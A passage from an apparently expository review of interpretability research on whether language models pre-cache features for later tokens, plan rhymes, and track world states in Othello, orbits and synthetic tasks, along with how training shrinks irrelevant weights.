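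Rofin and colleagues also trained transformers with one or both of the indirect routes blocked. They blocked pre-caching with myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) that stops the gradient from flowing from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier ones. Later positions can still read those activations, but training no longer adjusts the activations to suit them. They blocked circuit sharing by untying the weights, using one set for the positions before a chosen point and another for the positions after it.

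They tested this on two toy tasks with sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of three. In both tasks, the first ten tokens are random. In Majority, the last ten come from whichever tokens were most common in the random part. In Conditioned Majority, they come from whichever tokens most often followed the token A. Nothing helps predict a random token, so the features the tasks require are NTP-useless until the tenth position, where the network has to predict the first non-random token.

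For Majority, the researchers probed for the most common token so far, and for Conditioned Majority they probed for whether the preceding token was A. On the random part, the probes did worse in networks with both routes blocked than in networks with at least one route open.

The two routes had different effects on whether a network could do the task. Every kind of network solved Majority, averaging at least 96 per cent accuracy on the first predictable token. On Conditioned Majority, networks with pre-caching reached 99 or 100 per cent, but myopic networks reached only 76 per cent, whether or not their weights were untied. In the expected solution, the first layer of attention marks each token that follows an A, and the second counts the marked tokens. The mark does not help predict the next random token, so without pre-caching, training does not reward the network for computing it. Untying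 the weights does not remove that reward, because the later losses still send gradient back through attention.

The results for integrated influence were less clear. In Majority, circuit sharing accounted for most of the feature's growth on the random part, but this reversed at the tenth position, where the next token needs the feature. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching was responsible when the weights were untied, but there was no clear pattern in the ordinary networks, and probes read the feature less well from them. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients led the ordinary networks to a less robust shortcut. If so, ordinary training may not build a feature properly even when the task is designed to require it.

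### Children's stories

Natural text offers many more ways to predict a token, so the researchers repeated the comparison on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token extracts, with ten random seeds. The myopic models ended with an average loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the normal ones, so pre-caching helped considerably.

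Myopic training made little difference to syntactic features. Probes for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations did about as well on myopic models as on normal ones. In the normal models, direct influence on these features was much larger than pre-cached influence. This makes sense because knowing that the current word is an adjective helps predict that a noun comes next.

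Rofin and colleagues also probed for how far into the original story a token came, which is harder to infer because the extracts started at random points. Pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than direct influence in the two middle layers, and it began to matter only partway through training. The researchers take this as a hint that a circuit involving the feature developed then. The probed features are only a small part of what a language model computes, so the experiment does not show which pre-cached features produced most of the improvement in loss.

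### Comparing the next token with later ones

Retraining a large language model to record influences would be extremely expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore propose a ratio that they can calculate from the finished model alone. They remove a feature w at one position and measure how much each of the following predictions changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If d₁ is the change in the next-token prediction, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes in later predictions, then

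Q(w) = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁

Removing the feature changes all the later predictions together Q times as much as it changes the next one. When Q is 0.1, for example, the next prediction changes ten times as much as the later ones combined.

Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the finished model. Both parts of the gradient pass through r, so they differ only in the losses they start from. The ratio of their influences is therefore roughly the ratio of the increases in those losses when w is disturbed. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, the expected increase in each loss equals the divergence.

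Each of these steps is approximate. Removing a feature entirely is not a small disturbance, and no model matches real text exactly. The derivation also cancels a matrix that describes how easily weight changes move the activations in each direction. This is exact only in special cases, such as when the activations move equally easily in every direction.

The researchers calculated Q for features that an SAE had found in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each feature, they took texts that activated it strongly, set the feature to zero at its most active token, and compared predictions over a window of about ten tokens. Features with a very low Q included one for the word "An" and one for articles before nouns, both of which mainly affect the next word. Features with a very high Q included one for class and method definitions in programs and one for the terms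 of software licences.

Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. A log-normal distribution fitted to Q had a spread parameter of 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest. Artificially strengthening high-Q features also made the model produce more code and punctuation. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires more pre-caching because a model must track its structure. This is plausible because a line that opens a class definition affects many lines after it.

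Some of the extreme values of Q may arise simply because the next token in code is often almost certain. Removing a feature then hardly changes the prediction, so d₁ is close to zero and Q is very large even if the effect on later tokens is modest. The highest value in the study was above 13,000. The classification into formal and other features is also indirect, because one language model wrote descriptions of the features and another sorted the descriptions.

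Even a precise Q would describe only the finished model. A feature might have developed because it helped predict the next token, and affected later tokens only once other circuits began to use it. Its Q would then be high even though it developed through direct learning. The balance between the routes did change during training in the TinyStories models. Q also has no term for circuit sharing, which was the main influence on the random part of Majority.

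### Preparation or by-product

Probes can predict later tokens, to some extent, from a language model's activations at the current one. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features that are useful later even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the current token are also the ones needed for later predictions, so the model leaves useful information behind without being trained to do so. Wu and colleagues sometimes call pre-caching "deliberate", meaning that gradients from later losses shaped the feature, not that the model has intentions.

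They showed that pre-caching can happen with a task in which each step's input is a random number x and a switch. The right output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten steps when it is on. The easiest method for a small transformer is to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives and store it for later steps, although the output at that step never needs it.

Two-layer transformers learned to store values for later outputs even when the switch that makes an output use them was on only 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 90 per cent of stored values are never used. The transformers' normalised loss was 0.096, against 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Training can therefore maintain a feature even if its errors only occasionally increase the loss.

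The result was different on ordinary text. Using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, Wu and colleagues obtained a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. They also trained a model purely to predict the next token while it read earlier activations from a frozen normal model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to have raised the normal model's loss on current tokens by only about 0.02.

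In fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of open research models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between normal and myopic training grew with model size. That makes it harder to explain why the much smaller TinyStories models had a gap of 0.76, six times that of GPT-2. The experiments used different data, and the TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of their gap may come from myopic models learning more slowly. The gap shows that blocking gradients from later tokens hurts prediction, but it does not distinguish features that a good predictor needs from those that only make training easier.

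Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether predicting the next token competes with providing information to later positions. They added an extra slot after each input token. The model makes its prediction in the slot, and later positions mostly read the activations of the input token. Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at all five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. The separation should not have helped if the same features always served both jobs equally well.

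Much of this gain came from the extra computation. A control model had the same extra slot but used it for both prediction and preparation, and separating them beat this control by about 0.02 at every model size. Monea and colleagues emphasise that their advantage over the ordinary transformer grows with scale, but the part attributable to separation does not. Their results support some competition between prediction and preparation, though it harms performance only slightly in models of this size.

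Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-cached features are the ones that make later tokens predictable. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma 2's activations, and checked which SAE features lay close to the directions the map used most. Features with a high Q tended to lie further from these directions. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why probes can predict later tokens, but it is not evidence against pre-caching in general, because a model may store, for example, that a class definition is open without storing which token comes five places later.

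### Rhymes and other plans

A related question in research on planning is whether a model represents a specific later word and uses it to choose the words in between. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if the representation causes the model to produce both the later word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). They argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting like this takes no planning.

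Researchers asked Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the job. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were already active when it chose the article, and suppressing such features made it choose "an" less often.

This is planning by their definition, but it is not evidence of pre-caching. The "accountant" feature helps predict the next token, "an", so the direct gradient reinforces it.

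Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the rhyme matters several words after the line break. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line, and that suppressing them changed the wording of the second. Other models give mixed results:

| Study | Models | Result on couplets |
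|---|---|---|
| Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Features for the rhyme affected the output only at the final word |
| Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?* | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Changing activations at the end of the first line changed the rhyme and the words before it |
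| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Larger models planned forward, with no strong sign of backward planning |
| Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, but in most of their models the intervention worked only at the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may only change which word the model later attends to. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same in Gemma3 27B using a different method. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the completions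 took that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found better evidence of planning in the words between the line break and the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. The models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison. They pushed a model towards a new rhyme and found that the words it then wrote made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Both results could hold if models adapt only the last few words of a line, and Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of this local planning in the larger models they tested.

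None of these tests shows how much pre-caching there is. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if suppressing it changes the intermediate words as well as the planned one. A feature stored at the line break and used only to choose the rhyme would fail this test, although it would clearly be pre-caching. Results also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's computations on a prompt carried information mainly about the next few tokens when the text followed a formal grammar, but about much later tokens when the model had to find a path.

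### Which features remain unconstrained

Training can constrain a feature that the next token does not need if a later prediction depends on it. For example, if the model gets the location of Maria's key from the activations at "drawer" when it predicts a word three sentences later, an error in those activations raises the loss on that word, and training will tend to correct it.

Circuit sharing gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the same weights compute the key's location at every position, but only predictions at the ends of sentences use it. Changing the feature mid-sentence would not affect the loss, but changing the weights would, because the feature would then also be wrong at the ends of sentences. The mid-sentence values are therefore reliable only to the extent that the computation that works at the ends of sentences also works mid-sentence. A network that can distinguish the two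 kinds of position could compute the feature correctly at the ends of sentences but incorrectly in the middle.

A feature is unconstrained when no prediction at its own position or a later one depends on it, and changes to the weights can alter it without harming predictions elsewhere. A feature can be useless for predicting the next token (NTP-useless) and still be constrained. In the board game Othello, for example, Rofin and colleagues found that pre-caching and sharing both supported features for squares that did not affect the next legal move.

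Showing that no route reaches a feature is harder than showing that one does. In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues set aside 1,819 of the 16,384 SAE features because removing them had little effect on any prediction in the window. These are candidates for unconstrained features, though some may affect tokens further ahead. The rhyme information at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B is another candidate. Ma and Rui could decode it well, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect on the rhyme, because the model kept using the rhyme word itself. An error in the line-break copy would therefore have little effect on the choice of rhyme. If the copy is accurate, that is probably because weights that serve other predictions produce it, or because attention carries the information there incidentally.

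## How well sequence models track states they need not distinguish

It is hard to check whether a language model's features are accurate, because nobody has a complete record of the situation a text describes. With board games and simulated orbits, the researcher knows the exact state behind every sequence, including the parts that make no difference to the next token, and can compare that state with what a model has learned.

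### Boards that allow the same moves

The most common test is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own, and the trapped tiles then change colour. Researchers write each game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each square played, and train a transformer to predict the next token. If the training games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. To predict this well, the transformer has to compute which moves are legal from the earlier moves, without being given the board.

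Different boards can allow the same moves. If the row, the column and both diagonals through a tile contain no empty squares, no new tile can be placed in line with it, so its colour does not affect which moves are legal. The correct prediction is then the same for two boards that differ only in that colour, and the transformer can minimise the next-token loss without telling them apart.

In 2023, Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues reported that probes could decode the board from such a transformer's activations. Researchers took this as evidence that next-token prediction had produced an internal model of the game. But the probes' results depended on whether the labels identified each tile by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

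### What a model learns from a hundred examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that decoding the board from a model does not show that the model relies on it, because several different descriptions of the game may be decodable. They therefore test the model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when a small amount of data is consistent with many rules. If a model has learned to represent games as boards, it should treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike on any new task that depends only on the board.

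For Othello, their inductive bias probe first assigns each board a random label of 0 or 1. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, producing 100 fine-tuned models, and collect each model's predictions on sequences outside its training set. They use 210 orderings of a single ten-move opening so that a model can't score well merely by detecting that two sequences contain the same moves.

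Two scores summarise the predictions. The score for respecting state is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction. The score for distinguishing state is high if sequences that lead to different boards often get different predictions. Both run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A model that always predicted 1 would score high on the first and low on the second.

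Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a transformer, two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). Recurrent and state-space models read a sequence one token at a time and store what they carry forward in a fixed-size state. After training on 20 million games, each model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time. The last two columns split the score for distinguishing state by whether the two boards allow the same moves.

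| Model | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Boards with the same legal moves | Boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.708 for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing it. Learning to predict legal moves therefore did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and made it less likely to separate different ones.

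All five models separated boards with the same legal moves less well than boards with different ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to group boards by their legal moves. Boards that allow the same moves are probably also similar in other ways, which may account for part of the gap. But a second experiment also supports their conclusion. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the models often got some tiles wrong, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true boards.

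The scores depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. Comparisons between kinds of board are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

A model with a weak inductive bias toward the state may still hold information about it. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict whether black or white had more tiles, which depends on every tile on the board. A transformer pretrained to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.4 per cent for one trained from random weights. The pretrained model had evidently learned a good deal about the board beyond the current legal moves, even though it did not generalise according to the board from only a hundred examples.

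### Why the irrelevant squares are still decodable

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of findings. They trained a six-layer transformer on random Othello games and fitted probes for the contents of each square. They called a square useful for the next token if flipping its tile would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. The probes were less accurate for useless squares, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

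They then measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed to these features. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each route's integrated influence, which is positive if the route moved the feature towards its final form.

| Route | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
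| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct influence is indistinguishable from zero for squares that do not affect the legal moves. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still train the network to represent these squares. Sharing contributes more, which makes sense because a square that is irrelevant after one move is often relevant after another, and the same weights compute its contents in both cases.

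On this account, the early probing studies could decode the board because some gradient reaches the features for every square. Vafa and colleagues could also find that models neglect differences between boards with the same legal moves, because the features for squares that affect the current legal moves get an additional, direct gradient. The models would then represent the irrelevant squares, but less reliably than the others.

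The evidence for the account is fairly limited. Rofin and colleagues measured influence in only one training run and only on the 16 central squares. They did not test whether the weaker features cause the behaviour that the inductive bias probe detects. They also define useless squares by flipping one tile at a time. If a move is legal along two lines, flipping a tile on either line may change nothing, so both squares count as useless, even though flipping both tiles would make the move illegal.

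### Orbits without forces

The state is easier to write down in the orbital experiment by Vafa and colleagues. Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers asked whether a transformer that predicts positions as well as Kepler did would also have learned Newton's force law.

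A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planets' positions, made predictions on new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the inductive bias probe, it was then fine-tuned on labels that were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The fine-tuned models often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

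The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

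The result is less surprising given what the loss requires. The simulations leave out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet stays on a fixed ellipse, and enough past positions determine the rest of its path. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so encoding that mass would barely reduce the loss, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the formula was again wrong.

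Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token starts with a random embedding, so at first the network treats neighbouring positions as unrelated. In the trained model, a linear probe could read a coordinate from the token's embedding with an R² of only 0.86, and its reconstruction of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot compute a force without accurate distances. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had precise information about them in some form, and imprecise embeddings cannot be the whole explanation.

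To remedy this, they gave the transformer continuous coordinates, added noise to the training sequences so that it learned to tolerate its own errors, and varied how far back it could attend. With a long context, the transformer fitted an ellipse to all the past positions and continued the curve. When it could attend only to the immediate past, it developed representations of the force. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next one over a short interval. Both methods predict the orbit, and the context length determined which one the transformer learned. A researcher looking for the force in the long-context model would be looking for a feature that its task did not require.

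### When later tokens need the distinction

Two states that give the same probabilities for the next token may give different probabilities for later ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, to work out which histories a model must distinguish. An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories if they lead to different probabilities for any future tokens.

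One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. Suppose a predictor joins the sequence at an unknown point. If it sees 01, the next token must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If it sees 10, it cannot tell where in the cycle it is, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The two histories give the same next-token prediction. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a predictor that had merged the two histories would get this wrong.

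The predictor's belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden states of the process, given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the token x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

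Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on such processes and used linear regression to map the activations to the correct belief states. The most relevant process produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the belief states read from the transformer matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of 0.31. This comparison somewhat favours belief states because the regression was fitted to them. But in a control on another process, the regression found no structure when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

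No single layer held all these distinctions, so the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together. The final layer had lost much of the information, which was no longer needed to predict the next token. A researcher who probed only that layer would have concluded that the transformer did not keep the distinctions.

In a recurrent network, everything that affects later predictions must pass through the current state, so an optimal network cannot discard a difference that will matter later. A transformer, however, can attend to the original tokens again and recompute whatever it needs. Shai and colleagues did not prove that a transformer has to keep these differences, and they describe the extension to transformers as a hypothesis that their results support. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task without representing the belief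 states linearly.

Another test by Vafa and colleagues is consistent with this difference between architectures. An agent moves along a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. Only the two end positions rule out a move, so the three middle positions have the same legal next tokens. They differ in how many steps the agent can take before reaching an end. The transformer scored 0.483 for respecting state, the lowest of the five architectures, while the LSTM scored 0.782. All five models were again worse at distinguishing positions that had the same legal next tokens. A model therefore may not generalise by state even when it will need to tell those states apart later.

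Two different Othello boards can allow the same future moves, so predicting the rest of the game does not always require telling boards apart, even though Shai and colleagues suggest that the game's belief states correspond to boards because the board determines which moves can follow. If a tile has no empty squares in line with it, its colour can never change or affect a later move, because either would require a new tile in line with it. In random games, a model could ignore that colour and still predict every remaining token as well as possible. Pre-caching therefore gives the network no reason to keep the colour accurate, so its accuracy depends mainly on circuit sharing. Training can, however, reward the network for storing the colour of a tile that will matter ten moves later. Rofin and colleagues count both kinds of square as useless for the next token, so their average may hide a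 difference in how reliably the network tracks them.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A network's abilities can also show what it must represent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment behaves. This world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

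The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and with probabilities that do not change over time. The agent receives goals made up of at most n subgoals in sequence. Its failure rate is at most δ, meaning that it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the probability of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ for every transition, with an error of at most

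|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P and δ are both 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth when n is 101 and within 0.01 when n is 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a door opens it. We tell the agent either to press button A and then have the door open at most k times in a long series of pushes, or to press button B and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. As we raise k, its choice switches from B to A, and the value at which it switches shows how often the door opens.

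Goals that take several steps require a model. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach the right state immediately after its first action, its choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

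The theorem leaves most questions about internal features open. Its proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, not its activations, so the theorem does not guarantee that a probe can find the model or that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model can also have large relative errors on rare transitions. The original proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which leaves out the hidden states that interpretability researchers most want to read. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires a failure rate below one half and gives less accurate estimates. It also requires success on far fewer goals than the original theorem does.

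Even so, the guarantee covers only what the goals test. If no goal depends on whether a key is red or blue, an agent can confuse the two colours without doing worse on any goal, and its choices need not contain any information about colour. The loss leaves the shape classifier unconstrained in the same way.

### Training a network to keep the state

Next-token training sometimes fails to produce even a feature that is needed to predict the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using a graph with several arms leading out from a centre. The network receives a list of the graph's edges and has to write out the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, because it requires tracing the path back from the goal. During training, the network sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each later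 one, so it can find almost every step by looking up the next edge. This shortcut removes most of the training signal that would teach it to look ahead, and transformers failed at the task.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second objective that trains the state more directly. A small extra network takes the transformer's final activations at one position, h₁, together with the next token, and predicts the final activations at the next position, h₂. The gradient from this prediction also flows into h₁. The extra network does not receive earlier tokens, so h₁ must contain any information from them that the prediction needs.

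If a model predicts the next token perfectly, and an extra network perfectly predicts the next activations from the current ones and that token, then the activations at each position provably form a belief state, meaning they contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. This is because the activations h₁ at one position give the probabilities of the next token, h₁ and that token give the next activations h₂, h₂ gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The theorem still allows the activations to contain a feature that has no bearing on future tokens, as long as the extra network can predict the feature's next value, whether or not that value is accurate.

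Teoh and colleagues tested next-latent training on simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state is the taxi's intersection. An ordinary transformer and one with next-latent training both made only legal turns on familiar kinds of route. When random detours interrupted new journeys, 85 per cent of the ordinary transformer's routes were valid, against 95 per cent with next-latent training. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model that tracks the intersection should continue both in the same way. The ordinary transformer did so in 65 per cent of cases and the next-latent one in 71 per cent, a small improvement that is still well short of the 100 per cent that the true map would give.

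The next-latent transformer's activations also occupied far fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of 52.7 against 160.1 for the ordinary transformer. It solved nearly all path-finding problems of the kind Bachmann and Nagarajan designed. The benefits were slight on ordinary text. A next-latent model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2 per cent on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 58.8 per cent after ordinary training, but it predicted the next token slightly less well.

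Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, changed the training data instead of adding an objective. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a fixed rule. In one world, the action R always undoes the action L, so if the training data include L leading from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from state 1 to state 2. The researchers held out transitions that followed from the rule and the training data, and tested whether a network could infer them.

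Two training methods were compared on identical two-step paths. In next-state training, the network is given the intermediate state before it predicts the final one. In compositional training, it is given only the starting state and the actions, so it has to infer the intermediate state. Next-state training fitted the observed transitions perfectly but stayed at chance on the held-out ones, and larger networks and longer training did not help. Compositional training averaged 96 per cent accuracy for three kinds of rule: that one action undoes another, that two actions give the same result in either order, and that one action equals two others in succession. Neither method taught the networks that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

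Similar differences appeared in more realistic settings. In a simulated 3D house, compositional training raised accuracy from 51 to 93 per cent on transitions that can be inferred because stepping forward then right leads to the same place as stepping right then forward. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on relationships between people listed in Wikidata, a public database, with the names changed. Models almost never inferred held-out grandparents when they were trained on sentences that named the intermediate person, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". When the sentences left out Ines and described Vera only as Dana's parent's parent, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. The models did not learn to infer a child from a parent with either wording, perhaps because a parent can have several children.

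These experiments test predictions, not probes, but they also matter for reading states from activations. A network can represent every transition in its training data correctly without representing the rule that connects them, and a probe checked only on those transitions would not reveal that the rule is missing. Compositional training helps mainly with simple inferences. After training on two-step paths, transformers inferred 95 per cent of the transitions that followed directly from observed ones, 49 per cent of those that required another inferred transition first, and 15 per cent of those that required a third round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the second figure to 95 per cent, but accuracy still fell to roughly 20 per cent for the longest chains.

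## Whether training removes or preserves irrelevant features

A feature that the task does not need can fade, stay unchanged, or grow during training. In the three-input network, gradient descent left the weight k on the irrelevant input x₂ unchanged because the output did not depend on the hidden unit h₂. Real networks, by contrast, start with random weights, so their output at first depends slightly on every input, and training has to remove the influence of the irrelevant ones somewhere in the network.

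### How gradient descent shrinks an irrelevant weight

Suppose the three-input network's output is h₁ + c·h₂, where c is a further weight. In training x₃ is 0, so h₂ = k·x₂ and the output is wrong by c·k·x₂. If the loss is half the average squared error, and s is the average of x₂², one training step with step size η changes k to

(1 − ηc²s)k

Each step therefore multiplies k by a factor slightly below one. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) proves that this happens in linear networks of any depth if the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. In general, the factor is 1 − ηas, where a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the hidden unit and equals c² in the small network.

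k can stop shrinking before it reaches 0 because the same steps also shrink c. When the steps are very small, c² − k² stays constant, so only the smaller weight falls to 0. If k starts at 1 and c at 0.5, c falls to 0 and k settles at about 0.87. The output then no longer depends on h₂, so k has no gradient, and h₂ still encodes x₂.

Beneventano and colleagues analysed networks in which every input has its own chain of weights, one per layer. In these networks, full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at each step, removes the influence of each irrelevant input, but usually not in the first layer. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the probability that it clears all ten from the first layer is below one in a thousand.

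Most engineers instead estimate each step from a small batch of examples, and this shrinks irrelevant weights further. Some batches have a larger average x₂² than others. If one batch multiplies k by 1 − α + δ and the next by 1 − α − δ, together they multiply it by (1 − α)² − δ², which is less than the (1 − α)² of two full-batch steps. For batches of b examples, the average factor is

1 − ηas − (η²/2b)a²q²

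where q depends on the fourth moment of the irrelevant input (the average of its fourth power). Compared with the ordinary shrinkage ηas, the extra term is proportional to η/b, so large steps and small batches remove more.

The extra term also contains a, so it vanishes once the later layers stop using the unit's output. Batches keep k shrinking only if the network cannot fit every example exactly, for instance because some labels are wrong. The gradient then differs from batch to batch even at the lowest loss, so c keeps fluctuating around 0. As long as c² is positive on average, k continues to shrink. In the two-layer case, this takes time roughly proportional to b/η², and the bound grows very steeply with depth.

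Training can fit the data first and remove irrelevant features much later, if at all. Beneventano and colleagues trained networks on a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. They found that networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar losses, but those trained with smaller batches had less first-layer weight on the irrelevant inputs.

The theorem does not fully apply to networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Each unit is active on only some of the examples. An input that is irrelevant across the whole dataset may happen to correlate with the remaining errors on those examples, and gradient descent can then increase its weight.

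### Directions that never vary in training

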